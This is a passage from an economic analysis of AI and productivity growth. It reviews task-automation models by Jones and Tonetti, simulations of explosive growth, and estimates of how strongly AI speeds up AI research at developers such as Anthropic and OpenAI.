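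A few developers of leading models account for most of the world's investment in them, so aggregate figures may reflect these developers more than their customers. Productivity gains are also concentrated. Software-producing industries make up only about 6% of the US economy outside farming, but Bontadini and colleagues attribute more than 40% of the acceleration in productivity growth after 2017 to these industries.

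Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, looked for AI's effects on the industries that use it. In Census surveys, the share of companies using AI was 3.4% in 2018, 5.2% in 2022 and 4.4% in 2023, though the last survey asked only about the previous two weeks. Use was highest in information, professional services, property and company management, and lowest in farming, mining and construction. Highfill and Samuels compared the quarter of industries that used AI most with the rest, before and after 2021. Productivity grew much faster in the AI-intensive industries after 2021, and their main regression suggests that AI raised productivity and saved inputs. The result was weaker with a different starting date.

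This is weak evidence that AI had an effect. The later period covers only 2022 and 2023, when few companies used AI and industries were still recovering from the pandemic at different speeds. Highfill and Samuels also examined 38 outcomes, and about two would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if AI affected none of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more recent survey of over 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three.

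A slow start for AI would have a precedent in information technology. Robert Solow said in 1987 that computers were missing from the productivity statistics, and economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had become a major source of growth. By then it accounted for more than a quarter of US growth. Part of the delay came from the statistics, because the US Bureau of Economic Analysis didn't count software as investment until 1999.

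### How automation raises productivity

If AI takes over more and more tasks, earlier automation may be a guide to its effects. Jones and Tonetti model output as the result of many tasks that complement one another. Either machines or people can do a task, and the amount done of task i is

Y_i = ψ_ki K_i + ψ_ℓi L_i,

where K_i and L_i are the machines and labour assigned to the task and the two ψ terms are their productivity in it. Firms choose whichever is cheaper. If a machine costs $10 an hour and a worker $20, firms automate the task once the machine does half as much in an hour as the worker.

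At that moment, both cost the same for each unit of work, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Productivity growth, which Jones and Tonetti measure on value added, is

people's improvement + other sources + s_K × (machines' improvement − people's improvement),

where s_K is the share of income that goes to capital.

To apply this to history, Jones and Tonetti needed to estimate the share of tasks that machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and to judge how far each was automated in each decade. The average automated share for US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

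This rate is enough to split productivity growth into its sources. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them, which raises labour's effectiveness by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, that is 1.7%/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. Labour's effectiveness grew by 2.3%, so people getting better at their tasks and all other sources together contributed about −0.1%. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. That gap, multiplied by capital's average income share of 35%, accounts for essentially all of the 1.2% annual growth in productivity.

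The calculation assumes that the tasks firms automated were, on average, at least as expensive to do with labour as those they left to people. This is plausible, because machines tend to be good at work that people find hard, such as long calculations. If firms had automated the cheaper tasks first, automation would have contributed less.

### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Because the tasks are complements, the automated ones would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, so further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1987, the loss of productivity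 growth by 2017 would have been 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computers.

| Assumptions for private business | Machines' lead over people (points a year, at least) | Growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (main estimate) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | no estimate |

A loss of more than 100% means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is more worrying because if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum contribution of automation would be close to zero. Automation could still have contributed a lot, since the figures are lower bounds, but the method could no longer show it. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the measurement many times, which will show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent but not whether they are right.

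The estimates have also changed between versions. The 87% comes from the March 2026 version. In February, Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead over people at 5 points or more, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributed around half of past growth to automation. The evidence that automation mattered a great deal is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

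The result also depends on the assumption that machines would have improved at the same rate if nobody could have put them to new uses. Machine makers would probably have invested less in research if their market had been smaller, so the loss could have been even larger.

### Why unlimited software would add about 2%

Software makes up roughly 2% of US GDP. If AI made it free and unlimited, the other 98% of the economy would still need people, machines and materials. In Jones and Tonetti's model, GDP would rise by a factor of

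(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of the automated tasks in GDP. For software, this gives a gain of 2% at σ = 0.5 and 0.9% at σ = 0.3. Even at σ = 0.75, it is only 6%.

This is the most that improving a single input can add if the workers it frees produce nothing else. If the people who now write software moved to other tasks, they could add at most about another 2%. The starting share is also somewhat uncertain, because the industry figures used to calculate it leave out software that banks and carmakers write for themselves.

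The assumption about workers matters much more when AI takes over a larger part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and that AI does all of it, in unlimited quantity. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives a gain of only about 19%. This assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work stay idle. If they all moved to manual tasks and did them as well as the workers already there, the labour in those tasks would double and GDP would rise by about 48%. Many accountants would not be good electricians, at least at first, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and grow as people retrained.

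Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an example from Charles Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP again rises by 19%. The formula gives this result at σ = 0.2, where the lower σ cancels out the benefit of AI replacing half of inputs instead of a third.

These calculations describe a one-off rise in the level of GDP, with a fixed set of tasks to automate. They exclude any effect on invention from unlimited software or thinking.

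### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to include invention. The economy spends a constant share of output on research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Output then rises, which pays for more research. But ideas become harder to find as their number grows, and tasks that only people can do hold back both production and research.

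In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%.

In the other simulation, all machines improve relative to people as quickly as those in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model stops being usable by then. The starting growth rate is also about twice the average for US income per person since 1870, so the simulation begins with a sudden break from history.

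Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes in both simulations. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the simulation where historical trends continue, however, the two outcomes look the same for about 75 years, so today's growth figures can't be used to predict which will happen.

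The May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) raise growth in the computer-industry simulation to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. They raise growth only slightly in the simulation based on history.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback between automation and invention. Jones and Tonetti show that it is approximately

Φ = (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth.

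If Φ is above 1, the feedback is stronger than diminishing returns and growth explodes. Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1, if automation proceeds at its historical rate, people improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%. At the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, Φ is about 2. Even in the first case, the paper's more exact calculation shows growth eventually settling at 19% a year, though the economy would take well over a century to get there.

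The historical value of Φ is so close to 1 that small changes in the parameters alter the long-run result. With everything else unchanged, Φ would be 1.3 if σ were 0.5 and about 0.9 if σ were 0.2. The forecast of slow growth over the next few decades is much less sensitive to such changes, because the feedback takes a long time to build up in either case.

### Could automation speed up or weak links disappear?

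At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, the number of tasks that people still do would halve in 41 years, compared with about 17 years at the computer industry's rate. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people at almost every economically important task by about 2030, and so expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer learning from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could hardly show the effect.

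This objection is more about timing than about the model, which also predicts an explosion if machines take over every task. AI's rapid progress since 2023 is a good reason to doubt that machines will take over cognitive work at the historical rate. The case for robots is weaker, because someone has to design, build and install them. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of slow change, because they completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, more than 20 years ago. Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That is true of labour, but energy and land could then become the scarce inputs, and σ would determine how much they held back growth.

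Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the model's assumption that each new idea improves machines at all tasks in proportion. Inventors have strong reasons to work on bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. But they had the same reasons in the past, so the historical rate of automation already includes the results. Coey's objection is strongest if AI makes it much easier to direct research toward bottlenecks.

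Coey also suggests counting AI agents as digital workers, whose numbers could grow far faster than the human workforce. The model assigns each task wholly to machines or to people, but many people work with AI. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician faster without replacing them, it strengthens a weak link directly, and people could improve by more than 0.5% a year.

Firms may also find ways around the tasks that remain. A builder who can't automate wiring on site could have a factory install most of it in wall panels. Over decades, σ may therefore be higher than the usual estimates. Jones and Tonetti argue the opposite. They say the usual estimates of substitution between capital and labour, many of them between 0.3 and 0.7, are too high for their purpose because the estimates already include firms switching tasks from people to machines. Both arguments are reasonable, so neither 0.3 nor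 0.5 is clearly wrong.

### AI in AI research

Research on AI itself may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it.

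Anthropic considers both figures too high as measures of productivity. Writing more code does not always mean writing better code, and coding is only part of an engineer's work. If coding took up half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, the engineer would get only about 1.8 times as much done. Anthropic expects human review of AI-written code to become the next bottleneck, which would be a weak link within the laboratory.

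Results on well-defined problems are more striking. In a standard test of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. On an open problem in AI safety, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers had closed 23%. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

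Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done next. An AI judge that knew how the work had turned out preferred Claude's choice in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because the company picked moments when people had chosen poorly, the result shows that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

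OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, though the share may have started very low. AI developers such as OpenAI sell the models they describe, and outsiders cannot check most of their figures.

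### How strong the research feedback is

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research that improve one another, such as research on software and on other technologies. The mathematics resembles that of a production network, where a fall in price shrinks each time it goes around a loop of industries because every industry spends part of its budget on labour. Improvements in research need not shrink in this way, and if each one leads to a larger one the next time around, growth accelerates without limit.

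In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes around 2060. The results differ partly because Jones and Tonetti do not treat AI research separately. Their model has only one stock of ideas, so faster progress in AI has to pass through the whole economy before it can speed up research.

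Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. They multiplied three effects: how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product exceeds 1, AI progress accelerates even without more people or computing power.

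They set the first effect at 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the third at 6.5 from the relationship between computing and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. For the loop to reach the threshold, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5). Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available models gained 16 points. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold.

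A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. With these figures, the loop's strength is about 0.56. By the same formula as for the corn economy, this would multiply the long-run effect of outside improvements by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

Different assumptions could easily reverse the comparison with the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year. With the tenfold estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% gain. The 9% is also an average. If researchers' productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point.

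But the fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate and probably too high. It also covers only people's work, and laboratories spend heavily on computing for experiments as well. If people's work accounts for a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in that work raises total research effort by only about 3% per point. The available figures are therefore not enough to tell whether the loop is above or below the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

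Computing is the most likely bottleneck. About 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs, so adding AI researchers might only lengthen the wait for chips. Some algorithmic improvements work well only in very large models, which require more computing to train. AI progress could pay for that computing, since leading developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but data centres and power connections take time to build.

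Faster AI research also might not speed up the rest of the economy by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in work that computers can check automatically, such as software and mathematics. Industries that buy mostly such work would gain quickly, while a hospital or a building firm would gain more slowly because better algorithms do not directly lower most of its costs.
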